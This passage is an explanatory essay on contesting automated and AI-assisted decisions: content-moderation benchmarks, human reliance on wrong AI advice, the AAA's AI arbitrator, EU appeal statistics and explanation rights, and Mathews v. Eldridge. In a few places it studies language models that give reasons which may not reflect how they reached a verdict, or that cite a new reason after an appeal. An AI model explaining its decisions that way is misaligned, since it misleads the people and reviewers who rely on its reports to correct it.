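| Decide the same post correctly in every context (percent) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to appeals because they often supply missing context. For example, a user may explain that a bloody photograph came from a first-aid course. A good decider should change the verdict if the context matters and keep it otherwise. The best model did this for about a third of the posts, while the experts did it for more than four-fifths.

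Models built for moderation were weak at applying rules about a post's purpose and at recognizing when one rule overrides another. LLaVAGuard-7B had the highest score for spotting prohibited content, 83.7, but scored 35.9 on the first of these tasks and zero on the second. Such a model may correctly report that a photograph shows an injury but miss the exception for medical education, so the user gets an accurate reason for a wrong decision.

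Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest commercial models decide too readily when information is missing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.6 and 7.4 percent on posts where the text and image together were not enough to decide. But they scored 16.2 and 8.2 percent on posts where either the text or the image alone was enough, and a model that always decided too readily should have done very well on those. The results fit general confusion about the question better than overconfidence. Providing the relevant rules and relations raised the scores of eight of the nine models by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

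The benchmark explicitly asks models to identify rules. A model that succeeds could still reach its verdict some other way, so a high score would show that it can write good reasons, but not that those reasons led to its verdict. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 also produced early versions of the labels, which may have favored related models, although human experts reviewed the disagreements.

### Explanations that persuade

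*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) distinguishes the features that caused a model's decision from the reasons that convince a human reader. An explanation can identify those features accurately but fail to convince, or the reverse. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) show the effect a convincing explanation can have when the advice is wrong.

Their experiment dealt with the reports of illegal content that users in the European Union can send to platforms. The 450 participants, all in Germany, read a feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal, and participants had to choose the provision of German law that each one violated. One group worked without AI, another saw a single AI-suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, each participant got deliberately wrong advice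 on one of the two illegal posts.

When the advice was right, people who saw one suggestion chose the correct provision 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for those who saw arguments on both sides. That difference could be chance. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 46.0 and 74.0 percent. Wrong suggestions that were close to the right provision reduced accuracy the most. People who saw both sides took longer, with a median of about 236 seconds against 204 when the advice was correct.

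Participants also had to write their own reasons, which two trained raters scored. The scores did not differ reliably among the three groups, or between posts with right and wrong advice. The form asked everyone to mark the legal elements and quote evidence, which may have evened out the quality. Even so, someone who judged these reports by the quality of their arguments would have had little warning that some participants had received wrong advice.

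A truthful explanation can also be unhelpful if it leaves out another reason for the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant earns too little and has changed jobs too recently, but the letter mentions only the income. Unaware of the second problem, the applicant finds extra income, applies again and is refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem by having models explain denials that a separate set of rules had produced.

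### Judges rationalize too

It may be unfair to hold models to a standard that judges do not meet. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant appeared to influence federal judges, but none of them mentioned it. Posner and Saran suggest that a model may take judicial opinions too literally, treating the verdict as the product of the stated reasons, which may make it hard to get the model to decide as judges actually do.

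On this view, an opinion is a justification, and an appeal tests whether that justification is sound, whatever caused the verdict. Snell's appeal worked this way, since the court decided it based on the box he had ticked, and United's actual motive for refusing did not matter.

This works well for mistakes of law and fact. In the car accident experiment, an appeal court could have compared the judges' opinions with the file and caught those who misread where the parties lived, without knowing their motives. It could find an invented precedent or an overlooked exception in the same way.

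The approach is weaker in borderline cases, where sound reasons exist for both verdicts, as they did in the split appeals. Suppose a housing agency uses a model to decide which tenants may pay their rent late, and the model is more generous to tenants with English surnames. Each refusal may accurately cite a missed payment in the tenant's record. A reviewer who reads one refusal will find nothing wrong with it. The unequal treatment appears only when someone compares many decisions or submits the same request under another name.

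A model is easier to test for this than a judge. A judge cannot forget a case and decide it again with a different defendant, so Klerman and Spamann needed 61 judges to study one dispute. Anyone with the prompt, the file and the same version of the model can rerun a decision in minutes. A losing tenant rarely has these, so an appeal body would need the power to obtain them or to order the test.

Unfaithful reasons also waste the appeal. A tenant may prove that the missed payment was a bank error, only for the model to refuse again and cite a different reason. A human official could do the same, but an appeal body can prevent both by deciding the case itself instead of sending it back.

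### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private disputes, introduced what Mayer Brown calls the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. According to Arbitration Matters, the platform handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone and involve less than a set amount of money.

Both parties must agree to use the system. It summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check that the summaries are right. The system then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award.

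Consent deals with the fault Sheehan found, because parties who have agreed to an AI draft can't complain that they expected the arbitrator to write alone. Consent might not be enough in France, though. Mayer Brown points out that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, so a court there could annul an award if the human merely signed what the system had decided.

The parties should catch many factual errors when they check the summaries. A builder who reads that the roof was finished in June will know if it was finished in August, and the driver or passenger in the car accident case would have spotted a mistake about where they lived. The parties can also notice if the system has left out one of their arguments. But they check the summaries before the system drafts the award, so they cannot catch mistakes in the award's reasoning at that stage.

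That task falls to the human arbitrator, who can look up each authority, often in a few minutes, and reject a conclusion that does not follow from the contract. But an arbitrator who reads the draft first may defer to it, as the Dutch police experts may have deferred to earlier votes. Recording a provisional verdict before reading the draft would help here too. Instead of recommending one outcome, the AAA could also give arbitrators the best case for each side, a format that better protected Sekwenz and colleagues' participants against wrong advice.

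A single draft also doesn't show how often the model would have favored the other side. The AAA could run the system several times on each case and show the arbitrator how often each side won, which would identify the cases that need the closest attention.

None of the steps tests for unequal treatment across cases. A small contractor who suspects that the system favors large firms would have to compare many awards, and most arbitrations are private. The AAA could check more easily, by swapping the parties' descriptions in old files and seeing whether the drafts change. It also has more reason to check than a court would, because a court asked to annul an award cannot correct mistakes of law, so an error the human arbitrator misses will usually stand.

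## Appeals against platforms under European Union law

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, entitles people whose posts a platform removes to reasons for the removal. It also lets them complain to the platform and take the dispute to an outside body. Unlike parties who use the AAA's system, they have not agreed to accept a decision that a court will seldom overturn.

### A photograph removed from Facebook

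Facebook removed an artistic nude posted by a photographer in Czechia, even though both nipples were blurred out in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes only the last stage of the dispute, because Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies that review platforms' decisions. But the Digital Services Act sets out what the photographer could demand at each stage.

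Article 17 entitled the photographer to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. Facebook had to identify the restriction, the facts it relied on, the term the photo broke and why, any part software played in the decision, and how to appeal. A notice saying only that the photo violated community standards would not have been enough. Software may write the statement, and the reader cannot tell whether it gives the actual reasons for the decision.

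Article 17 does not cover everything moderators do. A label that leaves a post fully visible probably isn't a restriction, so a Bluesky user whose post is marked "rude" may not be owed reasons. Decisions by volunteer moderators, such as those who run Reddit's communities, probably count as the company's own only if the company instructed the moderators.

The photographer then had six months to complain to Facebook free of charge, and could point out the blurring. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and to reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified people and "not solely on the basis of automated means". These conditions apply only to complaints, so a model can still make the initial decision to remove the photo without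 human review.

Under Article 21, the photographer could also go to an outside dispute body, with or without complaining to Facebook first. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies, certified by regulators in eight member states. The user chooses among those that handle the platform, the language and the type of dispute. The service is usually free for users, and platforms bear the costs. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, explains that people can challenge removals, lost advertising income, suspended accounts and decisions to leave reported content online.

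The photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025. The Centre's reviewers looked at the photo, decided that it followed Meta's rules, and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta restored it on those terms in March 2026. Article 21 did not require Meta to do this, because the outside body's decision binds neither side. The platform only has to "engage, in good faith" with the process. Some governments had worried that a binding decision would obstruct access to the courts, which remain open to both sides.

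An outside body also cannot write the rules. It can only check whether the platform applied its own policy correctly, and a platform that dislikes the decision can change the policy. This limits the review of most decisions, because 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

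The Act also does not create a higher body to reconcile the decisions of the nine bodies. Two of them could interpret Meta's nudity policy differently, just as two Québec arbitrators differed over the same kind of time limit. A user who knows this can choose the more generous body.

### How often complaints succeed

The European Commission reports that in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

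Appeals Centre Europe alone received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. About 12,400 fell within its scope and contained enough information to process. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Its staff reviewed the content in 2,907 of these decisions and overturned the platform in 1,714 (59 percent). In the other 7,378 (72 percent of all decisions), the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

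| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre does not give the number of defaults for suspended accounts. The estimate in the table is roughly the total minus the other two types.

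The 59 percent therefore mostly concerns content that someone else wanted removed. The second row is more useful for a user like the photographer. The Centre's staff saw the content in only about a third of the removal disputes they decided, and in those they sided with the user about half the time. In disputes over nudity, they overturned 111 of 229 removals.

Most of the reviewed cases concern content that stayed online, because the Centre can open the link the user provided even if the platform sends nothing. Once a platform has removed a post, the link no longer works, and the Centre depends on the platform to supply the main evidence against itself.

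### When the platform sends nothing

A default decision is like a court's judgment against a defendant who doesn't appear, except that nobody can enforce it. This hurts suspended users most. The Centre asks for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but Meta sent one in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The other users could win by default and still be locked out, without learning whether anyone outside Meta thought their suspension was justified.

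Platforms give several reasons for not sending content to the Centre. They sometimes say they cannot find it, even though the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed to use for locating it. Sometimes they send only the user's profile description. Some argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possible violations, but the Centre disagrees. YouTube maintains that the Act does not cover comments.

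Privacy is a more sympathetic concern, because a suspended user's posts are personal data and may reveal things about other people. A platform has good reason to want safeguards before sending them to another organization. YouTube first sent content to the Centre only after October 2025, in the same period that the two completed a data-sharing agreement, which suggests that an agreement can resolve at least some of the difficulty.

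Other obstacles are technical. Eder and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems and to put together a user's history of violations. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, a German dispute body, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in platforms investing more in the system. Their account is still fairly generous to the platforms, since it attributes part of the problem to engineering. Austria's dispute body found that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44 percent of its admissible cases.

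A platform could also argue that the dispute bodies are not neutral, because they earn fees from cases and users choose where to take them, so a body known for siding with users would attract more business. The results at User Rights offer some evidence against this. In 35.8 percent of its completed cases, the platform changed its decision after seeing the user's explanation, before the body had ruled. The share varied from about 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another, which may reflect the platforms' willingness to reconsider as much as the quality of their first decisions.

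Platforms also do not always carry out decisions that users win after a full review. User Rights found that content ended up as it had recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok and around 13 percent at Meta, including cases where it had agreed with the platform. At TikTok, 69 percent of users got what they had asked for, compared with fewer than 7 percent at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, but it sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

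A platform can lawfully reject an individual decision, but one that rejects nearly all decisions, or rarely sends the content, would find it harder to show that it engages in good faith. The Commission has also begun to press platforms on their own complaint systems. In *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the law firm RPC interprets the Commission's preliminary findings to mean that robust appeals are a core obligation, with possible fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue.

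### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Reviewers see only the decisions that people contest, and people who have been wrongly treated are more likely to contest them. The 30 and 59 percent figures therefore don't measure how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions and 5 percent of them, or 50,000, are wrong. If one in five of the people wrongly treated appeals, there are 10,000 appeals against wrong decisions. If 1 percent of the 950,000 people treated correctly also appeal, they add 9,500. A perfect reviewer reverses the 10,000 wrong decisions and upholds the rest, so the overturn rate is 10,000 / 19,500, or about 51 percent. The error rate of the original decisions is still 5 percent, and 40,000 people who were wrongly treated never appealed.

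The two rates are connected by a simple formula:

overturned / upheld = (wrong / right) × (appeal rate of those wronged / appeal rate of the others)

In the example, 5% of decisions are wrong, and people who were wronged are 20 times as likely to appeal as people who were not, so 100 decisions are overturned for every 95 upheld. Platforms with very different error rates can therefore have nearly the same overturn rate.

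| Decisions that are wrong | Wronged people who appeal | Others who appeal | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 50% |

The same formula shows that the Commission's 30 percent is consistent with a wide range of error rates. Assuming reviewers made no mistakes, the error rate would be about 2 percent if wronged users were 20 times as likely to complain as others, and 30 percent if both groups were equally likely to complain. It could be higher still if spammers contest every removal while ordinary users give up. Nobody has published the two appeal rates, and calculating them would require knowing which decisions were wrong.

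The disputes at Appeals Centre Europe are an even less typical sample, because organizations choose many of them. The three civil society groups account for more than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68 percent of theirs. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of them comments comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these by the time of its report and overturned Meta in all 20. This is good evidence that Instagram should have removed those posts. But the group searched for violations, so the 100 percent rate doesn't measure how often Instagram wrongly leaves posts up in general.

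Default decisions can distort the figures further, because a platform that sends no information can raise its own overturn rate whether or not its moderators made a mistake. If the Centre counted its default decisions as overturned, its overturn rate would rise from 59 to 88 percent. User Rights reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those that involved a substantive legal review. Where it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66 percent of the cases on the basis of missing information.

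For borderline cases, even a complete and accurate record of reversals would be hard to interpret. Some posts might divide competent reviewers, with 60 percent choosing to remove them and 40 percent choosing to keep them. If a platform removes all such posts and one independent reviewer hears each appeal, about 40 percent of appeals will succeed, although none of the removals was clearly wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues faced the same problem with asylum judges, whose grant rates showed that they disagreed but not who was right.

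To estimate an error rate, a platform would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody contested, and have people judge them again without seeing the first decision. The sample would need to include both removed posts and posts left online, since a platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer posts.

These European figures combine decisions by people with decisions by software, including word filters, image classifiers and LLMs, so none of them covers language models alone. Platforms must disclose automation in their statements of reasons where it is relevant, so they could report human and automated decisions separately. But the automated decisions would still include both AutoModerator's search for "tren" and those of a model that reads the whole thread. The figures show that many users get decisions changed when someone reviews them, but not whether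 replacing moderators with models leads to more or fewer mistakes.

### Explanations under data protection law

When a lender or landlord turns someone down, that person's right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Digital Services Act does not help them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions in some circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

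In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

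The agency can easily produce that kind of answer for an ordinary credit score by changing the income in the formula and recalculating. A language model has no comparable formula, and its own explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. The company can instead change the income in the file and run the model many times on both versions.

It is less clear when the GDPR applies to moderation. Losing one photograph would probably not affect most people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account that provides someone's income might.

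### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organization must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

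Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. They include many of the systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits, as well as some that help courts or arbitrators apply the law. Content moderation is not on the list, so Article 86 would not have helped the Czech photographer. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. An opinion piece published by the research program AlgoSoc concludes that the right may have little practical effect, because the GDPR still overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. The consumer organization BEUC expects more of it in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), and insists that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

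It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as August 2, 2026, but an amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027.

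The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, including the section that classifies systems as high-risk. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter. One can argue that the right has therefore applied since August 2026, because Annex III already identifies the systems it covers. The opposing argument is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right cannot apply to any system before December 2027.

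A transitional rule in the same amendment supports the later date. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. On its face, this means a bank that keeps its present system unchanged may owe no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027. Until a court rules otherwise, a person who is refused a loan is safer relying on the GDPR, at least if no human had a real part in the refusal.

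### A reviewer who sees only the model's summary

The phrase "not solely on the basis of automated means" does not specify what the human must do. Suppose a model assesses the Czech photographer's complaint and sends a reviewer a verdict of "remove" and a one-sentence summary stating that the image shows a nude person with exposed nipples. The reviewer confirms the verdict without opening the photo. The platform can argue that it has complied because a qualified person supervised the decision and could have stopped it.

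The photographer can reasonably reply that Article 20 also requires diligence, and that it is hard to review a photo diligently without seeing it. The Court of Justice has already discounted a nominal human role in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. That ruling interprets the GDPR, and a court might be more lenient under the Digital Services Act, which requires only supervision by staff. But the requirement would be almost worthless if any click by a staff member satisfied it.

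A reviewer who sees only the summary can still catch some mistakes. If the summary describes a bowl of fruit, or the model cites the rule on firearms, the reviewer can send the case back. But the reviewer can't catch a mistake that the summary repeats, such as a false claim that the nipples are exposed. In the earlier example, 10,000 people had good grounds for appeal. If the summary repeats the original mistake in 60 percent of their cases, even a perfectly careful reviewer can correct only 4,000 of them. The overturn rate then falls from 51 to 21 percent, although the platform made the same number of mistakes. The platform could publish the lower figure as evidence that its moderation had improved.

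Opening the photo would remove that limit, although reviewers who see an earlier verdict may still follow it. The reviewer also needs the photographer's full complaint, because the model's summary might leave out the sentence about blurring. Platforms should usually be able to provide both, because their duty to reverse a wrongful removal implies that they keep the post for at least the six months in which the user can complain. They could also send an outside body the same file and the summary that their own reviewer saw.

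## What fair procedure requires: Mathews v. Eldridge

European law lists the steps a platform must take when someone contests a removal. Under American constitutional law, judges instead work out how much procedure each kind of government decision needs. They use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits stopped before he had a hearing.

### How Eldridge lost his benefits

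Eldridge began receiving benefits in June 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a back strain, and he later developed diabetes. In March 1972, the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named the doctors who had treated him. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote that his disability appeared to have ended. It said that his diabetes was under control, that his back was not severely restricted and that he no longer had emotional problems that ruled out all work. It also offered him time to send more evidence.

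Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency did not change its conclusion, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and his payments ended after July.

He could still have asked for reconsideration, then for a full hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally gone to court. If he had won at any stage, he would have received the missed payments. The dispute was therefore about whether he had a right to a hearing before the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that he did, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court had required one before officials cut off welfare. A *Goldberg* hearing includes notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to confront witnesses, a lawyer if the person hires one, and an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons based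 only on the law and the evidence presented. Two lower courts agreed with Eldridge.

### The three factors

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, held that judges must weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and the probable value of further safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

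Eldridge would get back pay if he won, so Powell treated his interest as receiving the money without interruption. People on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait, but disability benefits do not depend on need, and a recipient may have savings or a working spouse. Powell conceded that this difference is easy to exaggerate. A person too disabled to work can hardly take a temporary job, and a final decision took more than a year. The median disabled worker's family had $940 in liquid assets in 1965.

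Powell reasoned that a hearing would reduce the risk of error less in disability cases than in welfare cases. Welfare decisions often depend on whether an official believes a witness, whereas disability decisions mostly depend on medical evidence such as doctors' written reports and X-rays. Eldridge had also seen the agency's tentative reasons and answered them, and a representative could have read his whole file.

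On cost, Powell expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it was held. The government would recover little of what it paid to people who turned out not to qualify, and the money might come out of the budget for those who did. He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure. The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two.

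Both sides had cited reversal rates. The rate was 58.6 percent for appealed reconsideration decisions and 12.2 percent for all denials of benefits. The second figure fell to 3.3 percent without the mistakes that the agency itself corrected on reconsideration, typically within two months. Powell called such figures relevant but not controlling. Claimants could add evidence at every stage, and 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the file.

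That warning is fair, but it only partly helps the government. If new evidence so often changed the result, officials were stopping payments on incomplete files, and an earlier hearing might have completed some of them. The two lower rates also leave out wrongly treated people who never appealed, and the same omission makes overturn rates for European platforms hard to interpret.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He thought it speculative to assume that losing disability benefits causes only limited hardship, since Congress had presumed a need by creating them. He pointed out that Eldridge had apparently lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have undone that. Powell designed his test for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure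 can pass it and still ruin a claimant whose circumstances are unusual.

### One rule, two rulings

Suppose Ruth, who receives disability payments, knits blankets and sells them through a neighborhood group on a social network for roughly the price of the wool. The network forbids personal accounts to "carry on a business", and the benefits agency stops payments to anyone who "carries on a business". The network and the agency each give Ruth's posts to a language model, and both models classify her as running a business. The case is borderline because she sells regularly but makes no profit.

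The Constitution gives Ruth no claim against the network. Due process constrains what Powell called "governmental decisions" that deprive people of liberty or property, and the network is private. Its duties come from its own terms and from legislation such as the EU's. The network could still use Powell's three factors to design a sensible procedure, with its own costs in place of the government's.

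| Safeguard | Removed post | Stopped payment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the post comes down | Well before the payment stops |
| Reasons | The rule and the words that broke it | The same, with access to the whole file |
| Chance to respond | In writing, after removal | Before the payment stops |
| Human decider | If Ruth complains | Before the payment stops |
| Hearing before the decision takes effect | No | A short one if the result depends on believing her |

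Notice and reasons are worth providing in both cases because they take little effort and prevent a common kind of mistake. Ruth knows what the wool cost, which is information the model lacks, but she will mention it only if she learns that her sales are the problem. A workshop summarized in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* treated notice as a precondition of any challenge, and recommended that agencies not make decisions about individuals with systems that people cannot contest.

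Holding a hearing before removing each post would cost far more than most of the posts are worth to their authors, and it would leave scams and threats online in the meantime. Removing Ruth's post about blankets is less urgent, so the network could reasonably give her a day to answer first, especially if she were advertising for a fair that weekend.

The payment is a harder question, and the result in *Mathews* does not settle it. Powell accepted a paper procedure in which a physician and a trained layperson assessed medical reports. In Ruth's case, an official must instead decide whether she is telling the truth about her prices and what she means to do with her knitting. That is closer to the welfare cases in which the Court required a hearing. Replacing the assessors with a model also changes the risk of error, so an agency could not rely on the old ruling without measuring the new system's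 error rate.

Powell used no formula, but invented numbers show how the factors interact. Suppose the agency plans to stop 1,000 payments of $1,500 a month, 50 of them wrongly. If an official reviews every file before payments stop, at $100 each, and catches 25 of the mistakes, each mistake prevented costs $4,000. Full hearings might catch 40, at $1,000 each. But if they take three months to arrange, the agency also pays about $4.3 million to the 950 people who do not qualify while they wait, and each mistake prevented costs about $132,000. Holding the hearings within two weeks would reduce that to about $43,000. Most of the expense comes from the delay, so a quick telephone hearing for the cases that need one is much easier to justify than a trial for everyone.

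Whether the human reader helps is also an empirical question. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, although people can respond to new arguments in a way a mechanical process cannot. A reviewer who only second-guesses the model may therefore add mistakes, but one who has Ruth's receipts and explanation has information the model lacked.

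In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) discusses a similar pair of hypothetical cases: fully automated welfare decisions and a partly automated licensing procedure. Conticelli warns that automation can weaken human oversight, the right to be heard and the right to adequate reasons.

### What the balancing leaves out

The risk of error is hard to measure in a borderline case because the case has no agreed answer. An agency could instead estimate how often a second official, working independently, would reach the opposite verdict. If competent officials would split evenly on whether Ruth runs a business, her case carries about the highest possible risk on that measure, even if the agency's overall accuracy is excellent.

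A high overall accuracy rate can hide poor performance on borderline cases. If 95 percent of files are easy and the model gets all of them right, but it does no better than a coin toss on the other 5 percent, it is still right 97.5 percent of the time. Under Powell's approach, an agency could cite that figure to deny everyone a hearing, including the people in the hard 5 percent. Sending only those people's cases to a person would cost a twentieth as much as holding hearings for everyone.

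The factors also have no common unit. A budget office can calculate the cost of a hearing to the dollar, but nobody can do the same for the hardship of a family left with one bed, and judges who defer to officials are likely to hear more about the cost of the hearing. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects to the trade-off itself, arguing that vulnerable people should not be induced to surrender basic rights even if some calculation suggests that they would be better off. Powell would answer that hearings and benefits draw on the same limited funds. That is a reason to choose inexpensive safeguards, but it does not show that a person's claim to be heard matters only because it prevents mistakes.

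### How people judge a procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what makes people consider a legal procedure fair. In spring 1984, he surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler 1988) analyzes the answers of the 652 who reported substantial contact with the police or courts in the previous year. About half had called the police for help, 31 percent had been stopped by them and 23 percent had been to court.

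Seven things independently affected whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: their effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, people's chance to state their case, the quality of the decisions, the opportunity to correct mistakes, and the absence of bias. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a later summary by Tyler and a colleague, groups such judgments into fair decision-making, which includes voice and neutrality, and fair treatment, which includes trust and respect.

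Consistency is not among the seven, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion, possibly because people who have just dealt with an officer or a judge seldom know how anyone else was treated. Ruth can tell whether someone read her letter, but not whether the agency would have let a neighbor keep his payments. Public satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a system treats similar cases the same way.

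In an earlier study, *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, Tyler found that once he accounted for how fair traffic and misdemeanor defendants thought their treatment was, the outcomes of their cases explained nothing more about their attitudes to judges and courts. Outcomes may still matter, however. The studies relied on interviews, and people who lost may have judged the process unfair because they lost.

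*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment that varied procedure and accuracy separately. In it, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias.

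| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 points |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 points |
| Explanation | 12.8 points |
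| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

An appeal was worth about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants or 30 percent. Any difference was within 3 points, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 5 would be negligible. If people valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, an appeal should have been worth more in the system with the higher error rate. The researchers conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake.

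The finding counts against treating safeguards purely as error correction, but another possible explanation is that participants did not work out that an appeal matters more when errors are common. They were comparing six features at once, and Wang and colleagues did not tell them how often appeals succeeded. They also had no job at stake. A preference for human deciders is not evidence that humans decide better. An agency would be exploiting that preference if it added an official to reassure Ruth without giving the official time to read her file.

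### Like cases, individual cases and the same mistake everywhere

Suppose Ruth's neighbor Tom sells homemade jam at cost and keeps his disability payments. Ruth can object that the agency should treat like cases alike. In a 2022 article on hiring and lending, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman point out that two cases are alike only relative to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but very different as recruits for a men's basketball team. If a factory's software picks only one of them, the software is a poor tool, which mainly hurts the factory. Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision like this does not in itself wrong the person who is turned down.

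They accept that an employer who announces its criteria may owe it to applicants to follow them. That exception helps Ruth, because the agency and the network both published their rules. A public agency also has less freedom than an employer to act on its own preferences. Still, comparing her case with Tom's does not show which verdict was right, and the agency could treat them equally by stopping his payments too.

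Others reply, as critics of the sentencing guidelines did, that people deserve to have their own circumstances considered. But different results need not be inconsistent. If an official spares Ruth because she sells at cost, the official can write down that reason, and a colleague can apply it to Tom.

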